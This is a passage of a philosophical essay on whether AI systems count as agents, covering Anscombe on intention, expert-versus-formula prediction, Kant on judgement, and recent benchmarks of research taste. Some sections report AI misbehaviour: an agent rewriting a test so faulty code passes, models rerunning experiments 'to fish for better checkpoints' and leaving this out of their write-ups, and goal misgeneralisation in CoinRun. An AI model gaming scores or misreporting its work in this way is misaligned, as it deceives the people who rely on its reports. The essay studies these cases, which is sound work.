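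Her point about collaboration was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because language model agents can now write, test and repair a program for hours without anyone correcting them. Even in 2023 it wasn't enough to establish her conclusion, since a novelist who gets her subject from a publisher and her corrections from an editor is still an agent with a mind.

The objection about earthquakes is better, though not decisive, because Floridi and Sanders also required an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive, which should exclude an earthquake. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet these requirements, although they aren't agents. This seems right, because when a tentacle seizes a crab, the octopus is hunting, not the tentacle. Wong (2025) adds that many writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, assume that such systems can act and never ask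 how this is possible.

If agency requires intentional action, a system with no intentions isn't an agent, however successful it is. On that definition, Floridi describes only competence that improves with feedback. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, points out that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Some of the disagreement about agency is verbal in the same way, but whether language models have any understanding or intentions is not a verbal question. Floridi's main evidence that they had no understanding was their mistakes, and it has weakened as those mistakes have become rarer.

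### The question "Why?"

To distinguish intentional actions from merely successful performances, Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain kind of question "Why?" applies to it, one that asks for the doer's reason and not just for a cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause, but it doesn't show that knocking the cup off was intentional. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts that there could have been a reason, so the question applies. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question.

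Her main example is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. His arm is moving up and down, and his shadow is moving on the rock behind him. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is working the pump, and if they ask why he is doing that, he will say that he is filling the tank. Each answer explains the action before it. But if they ask why he is making a funny shadow, he may say that he hadn't noticed it.

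Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* gives the example of a man who directs the construction of a building by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting reports. If everything goes well, he knows what the builders have done because he decided it.

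Another of her examples contrasts this kind of knowledge with a record of events. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes.

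Not everyone accepts that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person recovering from paralysis who tries to clench a numb hand into a fist behind their back. They may be clenching it intentionally without believing that they are. Anscombe herself thought that animals have intentions even though they can't express them, so a machine's inability to answer "Why?" wouldn't prove that it has no reasons.

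Suppose somebody asks why a program using the eight-piece table moved its bishop into the corner in that 1984 ending. "Because every other move loses" is true, and would be a good reason for a human to play the move. But the program only looked up an entry, so the answer doesn't identify a reason the program had. The same would be true if the entry were wrong.

A language model agent can answer "Why?" fluently, but its answer might be no better than a stranger's guess, and how accurately models explain themselves is a separate empirical question. The shopping list example suggests a check that doesn't rely on their explanations. When a program fails a test, an agent that is trying to make the program work will repair the program. If it rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, it is more like a shopper who buys margarine by mistake and then changes "butter" to "margarine" on the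 list. Changing things to match a goal can't be all that separates acting from merely functioning, because a thermostat also changes the room to match its setting. The pumping man's actions are connected in a richer way, since if he learned that the tank was already full, he would stop pumping and so stop moving his arm. An observer can look for the same kind of order in what a machine does over a long task.

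### How much a result should change someone's mind

A machine's result is evidence of agency if an agent would be more likely than a non-agent to produce it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change:

*odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | agent) / P(result | not an agent)*

*P*(result | agent) is the probability of the result if the machine is an agent. For example, someone might start with odds of 1 to 9 that a machine is an agent, a probability of 10%.

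- If the result is 1.2 times as likely from an agent, the odds become 1.2 to 9. The probability is 1.2 divided by 10.2, or about 12%.
- If the result is 20 times as likely from an agent, the odds become 20 to 9. The probability is 20 divided by 29, or about 69%.

Nobody has measured how much more likely agents are than non-agents to succeed at a given task, but success at narrow tasks is clearly weak evidence of agency. Engineers know how to build devices that multiply, play perfect endgames or predict hurricane tracks without giving them anything like intentions. Extreme speed at arithmetic might even count slightly against agency, since the agents that everyone recognises are all slow at it.

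Repeating a narrow feat adds little evidence of agency either, because the successes aren't independent. Anyone who has watched a calculator do a hundred sums correctly expects it to do the next one correctly, whether or not it is an agent. By contrast, seventeen independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds of agency by about 22.

Flexible success on a long, unfamiliar task may be evidence of agency. Suppose a charity asks a language model agent to find out why its accounts don't balance. The agent has to choose which records to examine, notice when an explanation fails and remember the purpose of the search over hundreds of steps. Nobody has stored the answer in advance, and the best next step depends on what the agent has already found. States that work like beliefs and goals would make success much more likely. Still, the task may resemble others in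 the model's training data more closely than the charity realises, which would make success weaker evidence of such states.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a machine is an agent reaches a probability of only about 2% after a result with a likelihood ratio of 20. She can agree with others about the strength of the evidence and still think the machine is almost certainly not an agent.

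People who disagree about what an agent is will also disagree about how strongly a machine's performance supports the claim that it is one. A functionalist should treat flexible success as evidence of agency, because the kind of organisation she thinks makes something an agent also helps to explain that success. For Lance Fortnow, who attributes agency to a soul, even a brilliant feat of reasoning is weak evidence, since it is about as likely with or without agency. For those who think an agent must have its own survival at stake, a machine that kept itself going without help would be better evidence than one that proved a theorem.

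### When one machine succeeds in many fields

For most of the history of computing, Descartes's test from generality supported the sceptics, because each impressive machine was useless outside its own field. In 2026 a single language model can converse, program, make forecasts and work on open problems in mathematics, without engineers having built a separate mechanism for each task. According to Chai and Railton, AI researchers since the 1950s have commonly described genuine machine intelligence as having the problem-solving capabilities of humans. Machines are now much closer to that standard than to Descartes's clock.

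Descartes's test was meant to pick out machines whose skill ends abruptly outside a few tasks, and it no longer clearly excludes the most capable language models. These systems still do some things badly. For example, the language model agents in the *OpenLife* experiment had to support themselves and failed. But Descartes can't have meant that a being with reason never fails, since most people can't prove a new theorem and many would struggle to run a business.

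A sceptic can reply that Descartes was right about reason but wrong to assume that a machine would need a separate arrangement for each action. He never considered a machine that learns from an enormous record of what people have written. Such a machine could succeed in many fields because people with minds had succeeded in them first. Its breadth would then derive from human intelligence, just as the man who copies one grandmaster's moves against another owes his good play to the grandmasters.

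The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that even unlimited success in conversation wouldn't show understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, producing answers that satisfy Chinese speakers. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) notes that Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the system, carrying out the program. Functionalists reply to Searle that the person is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Whichever side is right about understanding, the example proves little about agency, because the person in the room is following the rules on purpose.

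Sceptics can also point to machines' limited independence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems; it cannot feed itself". The *OpenLife* agents were bad at both. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* similarly argues that current systems pursue objectives within rigid boundaries that people have programmed, can't authentically shape how they engage with the world, and lack critical self-reflection.

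These doubts about the systems' independence are reasonable, but they don't explain away the systems' success. A system could also act without being independent, as the girl did when she carried a cup upstairs because her sister told her to.

The idea that models only echo people becomes harder to defend as their results become more original. The open mathematical problems had no written solutions for a model to copy. Floridi himself thought the comparison with parrots was only partly apt, because language models restructure what they have learned and don't simply repeat it. Block also allowed that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have intelligence of its own. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* argues that when machines form hidden representations and generate new variables, it becomes harder to justify denying that they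 understand.

Whether today's models are agents is the question in dispute, so neither side can use them as a settled example. This applies to a sceptic who might cite them as proof that a machine can be competent in many fields without being an agent. The defender has the stronger case on flexible problem-solving, because lookup tables and simple echoing can't explain the models' record. But if Block is right that the source of behaviour matters, we would learn more from finding out what inside a model led it to solve one problem than from seeing it solve a hundred more.

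## Judgement and calculation

Many people who accept that a single model can solve hard problems in many fields still say that it only calculates, whereas an agent can judge. Whether this is a good reason to deny that machines act depends on what "judgement" means. People use the word for at least four things, all of which happen in hospitals:

- Estimating: reaching a conclusion about the facts without a formula, as when a doctor guesses from experience how soon a patient will recover.
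- Valuing: deciding what outcomes are worth, as when the patient weighs an extra year of life against the pain of treatment.
- Applying rules: deciding whether a rule covers a particular case, as when a nurse decides whether a patient's lifelong friend may visit a ward that admits only family.
- Commitment: holding oneself to getting things right, as when a doctor goes back to a diagnosis she has already signed because something about it bothers her.

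### Reasoning as reckoning

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that all reasoning is calculation. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. In his account, arithmeticians add numbers, logicians add statements together to reach a conclusion, and lawyers add laws and facts to find out who has done wrong. Later in the century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who designed an early machine that could multiply, hoped to turn reasoning into literal calculation. He planned an artificial language with a symbol for every basic concept, so that two philosophers who disagreed could take up their pens and calculate who was right.

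On this view, judgement is just calculation that nobody has written down yet, and a machine that calculates better than people could in principle reason better too.

Hobbes equated reasoning with calculation, but he thought calculation finds only the means to ends that desire supplies. He compared thoughts to scouts that search for a way to the things a person desires. He also said that when two people's calculations disagree, they must appoint someone to judge between them and accept the verdict, because nature provides no standard of correct reasoning to settle the matter.

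### Formulas against experts

Researchers have compared estimating with calculation for longer than any other kind of judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a fixed formula. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20, depending on how strictly they were chosen. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Most of the studies concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness.

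One study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation to predict first-term grades. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions using the same two numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's actual grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences were not statistically significant, but the extra information evidently did not make the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

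In another study, Ernest Burgess looked back at 1,000 prisoners released on parole and counted how many of 21 factors were in each one's favour. Two prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting which prisoners would succeed (85% and 80% correct, against 76%). They were much worse at predicting failures (30% and 51%, against 69%), even though only they could set doubtful cases aside.

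Later research supports Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. The mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did better in only a small minority.

Part of the explanation is that people are better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them. In one of Meehl's studies, skilled readers rated interviews on several specific factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted how the cases would develop, but the readers' own overall predictions were no better than chance. The formula would have been useless without the ratings, so the readers contributed to its success.

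Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it does not account for broken legs. But experts are likely to see such exceptions too often. When counsellors in one of the studies knew a formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula.

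Estimating better is therefore unlikely to be what separates agents from machines. The clerk's equation did at least as well as the counsellors, and nobody would call it an agent.

### What an outcome is worth

Two people can agree about the facts and still have good reason to choose differently, because they value the outcomes differently. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) turns this into an economic model. It describes recent AI as a technology for prediction, and uses "judgment" only for working out how good or bad each possible result would be.

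In a simple version, somebody chooses between a safe action, which pays *S* whatever happens, and a risky one, which pays *R* if things go well and *r* if they go badly. *S* lies between *R* and *r*. If *μ* is the probability that things go well, the risky action has the higher average payoff when

*μR* + (1 − *μ*)*r* > *S*

Subtracting *r* from both sides and dividing by *R* − *r* gives the probability of success that would justify the risk:

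*μ* > (*S* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*)

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. Suppose that refusing a payment is worth 0 to the bank, approving a genuine one earns 10, and approving a fraudulent one costs 40. The bank should approve a payment if the probability that it is genuine is above 40/50, or 0.8. At a second bank, approving a fraudulent payment costs 90, perhaps because its customers are quicker to leave, so its threshold is 90/100, or 0.9.

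If both banks use the same software and it estimates a 0.85 probability that a payment is genuine, the first bank should approve the payment, for an average gain of 2.5. The second should refuse it, because approving it would lose 5 on average. A more accurate forecast might change one bank's decision, but no forecast could show that either bank had the wrong threshold.

In this model, a forecast can be worthless until somebody has worked out what each action would be worth in the circumstances forecast. Suppose a manager knows that the risky action will either earn 10 or lose 40, but doesn't know which result would follow in which circumstances and thinks the two equally likely in all of them. The action is then worth −15 to her on average in any circumstances, so she will choose the safe action even if a machine tells her exactly which circumstances will arise. Agrawal and colleagues conclude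 that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable, provided that judgement is not too difficult.

They assumed that only humans can judge in this sense, because in 2018 no AI system could work out what people want except by crude experiment in closed environments. That assumption looks much weaker now. A language model that reads a bank's complaints can reasonably estimate what a wrongly refused payment costs. Chess programs have long scored positions by how much each one helps to win.

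But these values depend on an aim somebody else supplied. Working out what a position is worth to a player who wants to win, or what a refusal costs a bank that wants to keep its customers, is estimating. Deciding whether to want those things is a further step. So the economists' distinction raises the problem of borrowed goals again, and gives no separate reason to deny that machines are agents.

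### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, he regarded the capacity for judgement as the central faculty of the human mind. He observed that a doctor can know enough pathology to teach it well and still go wrong with the patient in front of him. More rules would not be certain to help, for the following reason:

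1. To apply a rule, a person must recognise that the case falls under it.
2. If she needed another rule to recognise this, she would first have to recognise that the case fell under that other rule.
3. She would then need a third rule, and so on without end.
4. So she must at some point apply a rule without a further rule that tells her how.

Kant called this ability a talent that people can practise but that nobody can teach them.

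Kant's argument resembles the regress of inner directors, and a machine can stop it in a similar way. A calculator instructed to add doesn't look up how to obey, because its circuits respond to the instruction by adding. Kant's argument shows that intelligent behaviour must at some point involve applying a rule without consulting another, but not that only a mind can do this.

The calculator's task is easy because its designers decided in advance what every key press means. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a harder example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or a child's toy car. A programmer could list answers for these cases, but the list would not help when somebody arrived on a kind of scooter invented after she wrote it. AI researchers ran into this problem in practice. Agrawal and colleagues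 recall that the rule-based programs of the 1960s and 1970s led to strong chess-playing machines and guided factory robots in tightly controlled settings, but that by the 1980s it was clear they could not cope with the complexity of many ordinary settings.

Kant thought that rules can't supply judgement but examples can sharpen it, and he compared examples to the frame that supports a child learning to walk. Language models also learn mostly from examples. If a current model is asked about the scooter, its answer will take into account why a park might ban vehicles, and will probably be much like a sensible park keeper's. Kant's argument is therefore a better objection to the rule-based programs than to language models.

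### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became one of the best-known critics of his own field, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding is a matter of calculation, and people can program a computer to do it. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on a whole human life, including emotions, and the person who chooses is responsible for the result.

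The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that people could not tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, and that some of these might be correct, but he thought the computers would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. He concluded that people ought not to give computers such work. More accurate verdicts would not have changed his mind, because he objected to the grounds for the decisions.

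Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who trained as a computer scientist, made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do well "reckoning", a word Hobbes also used. Judgement, for Smith, is careful thought that is grounded in an ethical commitment and responsive to the actual situation. Somebody with judgement knows that the world is different from her picture of it, and gives up the picture if the two conflict. A pharmacist shows judgement if her software lists two drugs as safe together but she stops the treatment because the patient has turned grey. Smith agreed with the philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn", but he did not claim that a machine could never have judgement.

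Smith's account combines the ability to correct mistakes with caring about them. A driverless taxi has some of this ability, since it will stop for a wall that is missing from its map. It is much harder to say whether the taxi could care about having an accurate map, and being able to correct the map doesn't settle that question.

### Predicting what experts will prefer

Researchers have recently begun testing whether language models can tell which scientific ideas are worth pursuing, an ability scientists often call taste. Two of the tests compare models' judgements with those of experts or journals.

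*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests would miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the answers to each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals.

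The human results need some care, because Baig and colleagues report several rates of agreement for different sets of judgements:

- Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.
- After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident.
- For the 92 final pairs, the estimate is 77%. These are pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.
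- On 50 of those pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

The 77% and 83% therefore come from the same test. The 77% covers more pairs, 85 in all, because Baig and colleagues could take the two scores in a pair from different people. They think doing so slightly understates how much researchers agree. Neither figure measures how often researchers agree about ordinary proposals, because the team chose pairs that were clear-cut.

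The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, but this fell to 48% when it did little reasoning before answering. None of the other models was clearly better than chance.

Much of Fable 5's trouble came from pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the other 18. Both humans and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

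*TASTE* mainly measures estimating, because the models had to predict what somebody else preferred. The preferences involved valuing. In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from how researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility. A model could predict all of this without valuing any of the research. Its failure to set the question aside is more like a failure to apply a rule.

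Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions in place of individual opinions. They reduced 120 recent management articles to their research questions and theoretical framing, then asked models which of four journal tiers had published each one. Eleven leading models from March 2026 averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, although their instructions set out criteria for originality and usefulness. Six of them never put an idea in the lowest tier.

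The human experts were not much better. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2%, and their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 articles on which they didn't tie.

Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four models on 4,479 research ideas, each labelled with the tier of the journal that had published it. The best, a small model that ran on modest hardware, scored 59.2%. Across eight social sciences, the best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

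The comparison makes the untrained models look worse than they were. When they only had to pick which of two ideas had appeared in the better journal, several were right 74% to 79% of the time, and fine-tuning raised one model from 76.0% to 84.3%. This suggests that they could often rank ideas but could not locate the boundaries between journal tiers. Similarly, the editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries in different places. Journal tiers are also an imperfect measure of quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that predicts them well may have learned the journals' biases as well as their good judgement.

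This test also measures estimating, but it is relevant to applying rules as well. Journals have no written rule that defines a top-tier idea, and telling the models what to look for helped little. Rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the right tier in writing didn't help much either, and reached only 40.3%. Examples worked far better than both, so a machine learned from examples much as Kant would have expected people to.

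### Choosing experiments

Experts can be wrong, but in some fields researchers can check a choice against its results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote all the code so that programming skill could not decide the outcome. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and the same 40-hour limit on computing time. At least two experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt became the standard.

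The measure was how much computing time a model needed to reach a given score compared with the best expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model from 2023 scored 0.03. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for a human.

The experts kept some advantages. The best of them first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did the experts' solutions, so this is weak evidence of a difference from people.

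*TasteVal* measures estimating, here meaning guessing which experiment will succeed. Its designers had already done the valuing when they chose the problems and the scoring method. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models, which had to work out for themselves what a good solution would be. That task is closer to applying a rule whose meaning is partly open. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had known the scoring method, so the test doesn't show how they would have done without it.

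Models have done worse when they also had to find a promising idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a more generous reading, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short, so thinking of the idea was not the only difficulty.

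Other researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review what the agents had produced after six days. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and to recognise when an approach had failed.

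These two tests measure a good deal of practical skill as well as estimation, and each covers only one or two research questions. Their results are reasonably consistent with those of *TasteVal*. The models estimate well when someone has defined the problem and feedback is quick, but less well when they have to judge their own progress.

### Whether the boundary only moves

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that people judge and machines calculate. A critic can reply that choosing experiments didn't need judgement. But if she says this every time a machine succeeds, "judgement" will come to mean whatever machines can't yet do, and nothing could show that a machine has it.

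The critic can avoid this by first saying what she means by "judgement". If she means estimating, machines already do it, in some fields better than experts. This is true even though a model's estimates consist of multiplications and additions. Nobody wrote a formula for a good management paper, and nobody could extract one that a person could follow from the fine-tuned model's four billion numbers. Hobbes was right that a machine could do such work by adding, but Leibniz's plan of defining every concept first turned out to be unnecessary.

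If she means applying rules, the boundary has moved. Earlier programs failed outside controlled settings, but models now handle most unforeseen cases sensibly, even if they still make mistakes like the ones in *TASTE*. The difference between people and machines in applying rules is reliability.

Valuing, by contrast, would remain distinct from prediction however accurate the predictions became. A model could predict a bank's priorities perfectly without sharing them. To value something is to have a certain attitude towards it, and predicting other people's attitudes accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

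### Looking for commitment

None of these scores measures commitment. A bored student who is good at guessing what examiners want can get excellent marks, and a model could likewise predict every label in *TASTE* without caring whether the research was good.

When the two models in the Epoch AI test made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Owen and Bye report that both models wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In the trial with unpublished papers, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automated reviewers.

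This counts against the idea that these models were committed to getting things right, but it isn't conclusive, because human scientists who care about the truth also sometimes repeat an analysis until they like the answer. Owen and Bye think it's unclear whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or incoherent.

Researchers could test for commitment more directly. Suppose an agent finishes a report that passes every automatic check, and then comes across a file showing that the main figure is wrong. Correcting the figure will use up the rest of its budget and lower its score. Somebody committed to accuracy would correct the figure anyway, or at least admit the mistake.

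An agent that favoured accuracy once might only be repeating what its developers had rewarded. That explanation would become less convincing if the agent kept favouring accuracy in many unfamiliar situations, even to its own disadvantage and when nobody seemed likely to notice. The habit's origin in training would not count against it, any more than a person's upbringing counts against their habits. A functionalist could reasonably conclude that such an agent was committed to accuracy.

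Weizenbaum and Smith would probably not be satisfied. Part of their point is that a judge or a doctor has to live with having been wrong. If commitment requires having something to lose, two people could watch an agent correct a report and still disagree about whether the agent was committed, because one thinks that nothing can matter to a machine. More tests of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, which also divides functionalists from those who think agents must be alive or able to feel.

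### Acting without judgement

Even if machines lack commitment, they could still be agents, because animals seem to act with very little judgement. A fox that pounces on a vole in long grass has to estimate where the vole will be when the fox lands. It doesn't have to work out what the vole is worth, because it is already hungry, and it has no rule to apply. If it misses, it tries again because it is still hungry, not because it holds itself to a standard of accuracy. Yet the fox is plainly trying to catch the vole. Of the four kinds of judgement, it seems to need only estimating, which is the kind machines are best at.

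Davidson's view of belief is the best argument on the other side. He held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that a belief may be false. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises his belief was wrong. On this view, anyone who acts for reasons must understand the difference between how things seem and how they are, which is close to part of what Smith calls judgement. Davidson thought this understanding required language, so the fox would not count as acting for reasons.

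Norman Malcolm's example of a dog suggests that this demands too much. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it stands at the foot of the oak and barks up into it. The natural explanation is that the dog wants the cat and thinks the cat is up the oak. It has made a mistake without needing any idea of what a mistake is.

Comparing a language model with a dog is also awkward for anyone who sides with Davidson. The model can discuss its errors at length, and will often withdraw an answer when somebody shows that it is wrong, which no dog can do. If only a grasp of error mattered, the model would have a better claim to be an agent than the dog. Davidson could reply that the model's words must first mean something to it, and that they can't unless it has learned them through dealing with the things they describe. That reply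 depends on how words get their meaning, and no longer on judgement.

Weizenbaum's warning still applies even if machines count as agents without a controller, because it was about which tasks people should hand over to them. A dog is an agent if any animal is, but nobody would let a dog sentence a criminal, so being an agent is not enough to qualify something for that task.

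## Whether the internal states of today's AI systems control what they do

If the right organisation is enough for agency, whether today's AI systems are agents depends on what happens inside them. A language model agent that finishes a long task behaves as though it had beliefs and goals. Researchers can now alter some of a model's internal states and test whether its behaviour changes.

### Watching a system and opening it up

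Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of investigating whether something is an agent. Researchers who take a behavioural approach, as Turing and Dennett did, watch what the system does and ask whether treating it as an agent helps to explain it. Researchers who take an architectural approach ask which internal mechanisms make action possible. Wong counts very different philosophers as architectural, including Anscombe, who requires a capacity for reason, and Barandiaran, who requires a self-sustaining organisation.

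People who rely on behaviour see agents too easily, and will describe even moving triangles in a short film as acting on purpose. Relying on architecture may exclude a system only because it is built unlike a human or an animal. Wong concludes that researchers need both kinds of evidence. He points out that if we found nothing inside a system that could support agency, we would stop calling it an agent however well it behaved.

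Good behaviour can also hide which goal a system is pursuing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program reliably reached it. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with two goals, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

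### What happens when a road closes

Suppose two driverless vans take parcels from a depot to a station. One follows a stored list of turns that leads over a bridge. The other uses a map to work out the quickest route, which also crosses the bridge. On an ordinary day, an observer couldn't tell them apart. But if the council closes the bridge and sends both vans a message about it, the first van still drives up to the barrier, while the second takes the ring road.

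*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing actions if its actions affected the world differently, provided it could find out about the change. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water well, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

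The change doesn't have to be as drastic as a closure. Suppose the bridge route takes 10 minutes when traffic is light and 30 minutes in a jam, while the ring road always takes 15. If *p* is the probability of a jam, the average time over the bridge is

10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*

This is more than 15 minutes when *p* is above 0.25. If researchers vary the traffic and the planner switches to the ring road at about that point, they have good evidence that it is trying to save time. The memorised route stays the same whatever *p* is.

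Ward and colleagues define intention in a similar way. An agent intends an outcome of its action if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. Suppose the planner scores 20 points for a delivered parcel and loses a point for every minute of driving:

- Driving over the bridge takes 10 minutes and scores 10.
- Staying in the depot scores 0, because the parcel doesn't arrive.
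- If a cyclist were certain to deliver the parcel, staying in the depot would score 20. This is at least as good as driving, so the planner intends the parcel to arrive.
- The van also splashes a pedestrian on the way. If the pedestrian were certain to get wet anyway, staying in the depot would still score 0. The planner therefore doesn't intend the splash.

Researchers rarely know how a real system scores its options, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If both vans are told that the cyclist has already delivered the parcel, the planner stays in the depot but the other van still drives to the station, so by this test only the planner intended to deliver the parcel.

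Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user said an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The test therefore implies that the model intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user, which seems reasonable.

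The test goes wrong in another case. The model agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger of the request more obvious. A change in behaviour can therefore have a cause other than the outcome the researchers had in mind.

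Kenton and colleagues add that a system can fail their test even when the process that created it passes. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Likewise, a program that has finished learning usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, though retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different program. A language model can still adapt after developers stop adjusting its internal settings, which they normally do before release, because it can read that a bridge is closed and plan another route.

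Passing these tests doesn't prove that a van plans. An engineer could give the first van a spare list of turns to use whenever the bridge is closed. Researchers would soon expose this by closing other roads, but a van with a long enough list could pass any fixed set of tests, as Block's lookup-table machine does in conversation. A more direct test would be to check whether the van contains a map and whether changing the map changes the route.

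### The case for beliefs and desires

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that accurate internal representations of the world can help with prediction. They are replying to critics who claim that language models can't have beliefs because their developers train them only to predict text. For example, the next move in the written record of a board game is much easier to predict if one keeps track of the pieces. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that a model that learned to predict moves in the game Othello maintains an internal representation of the board.

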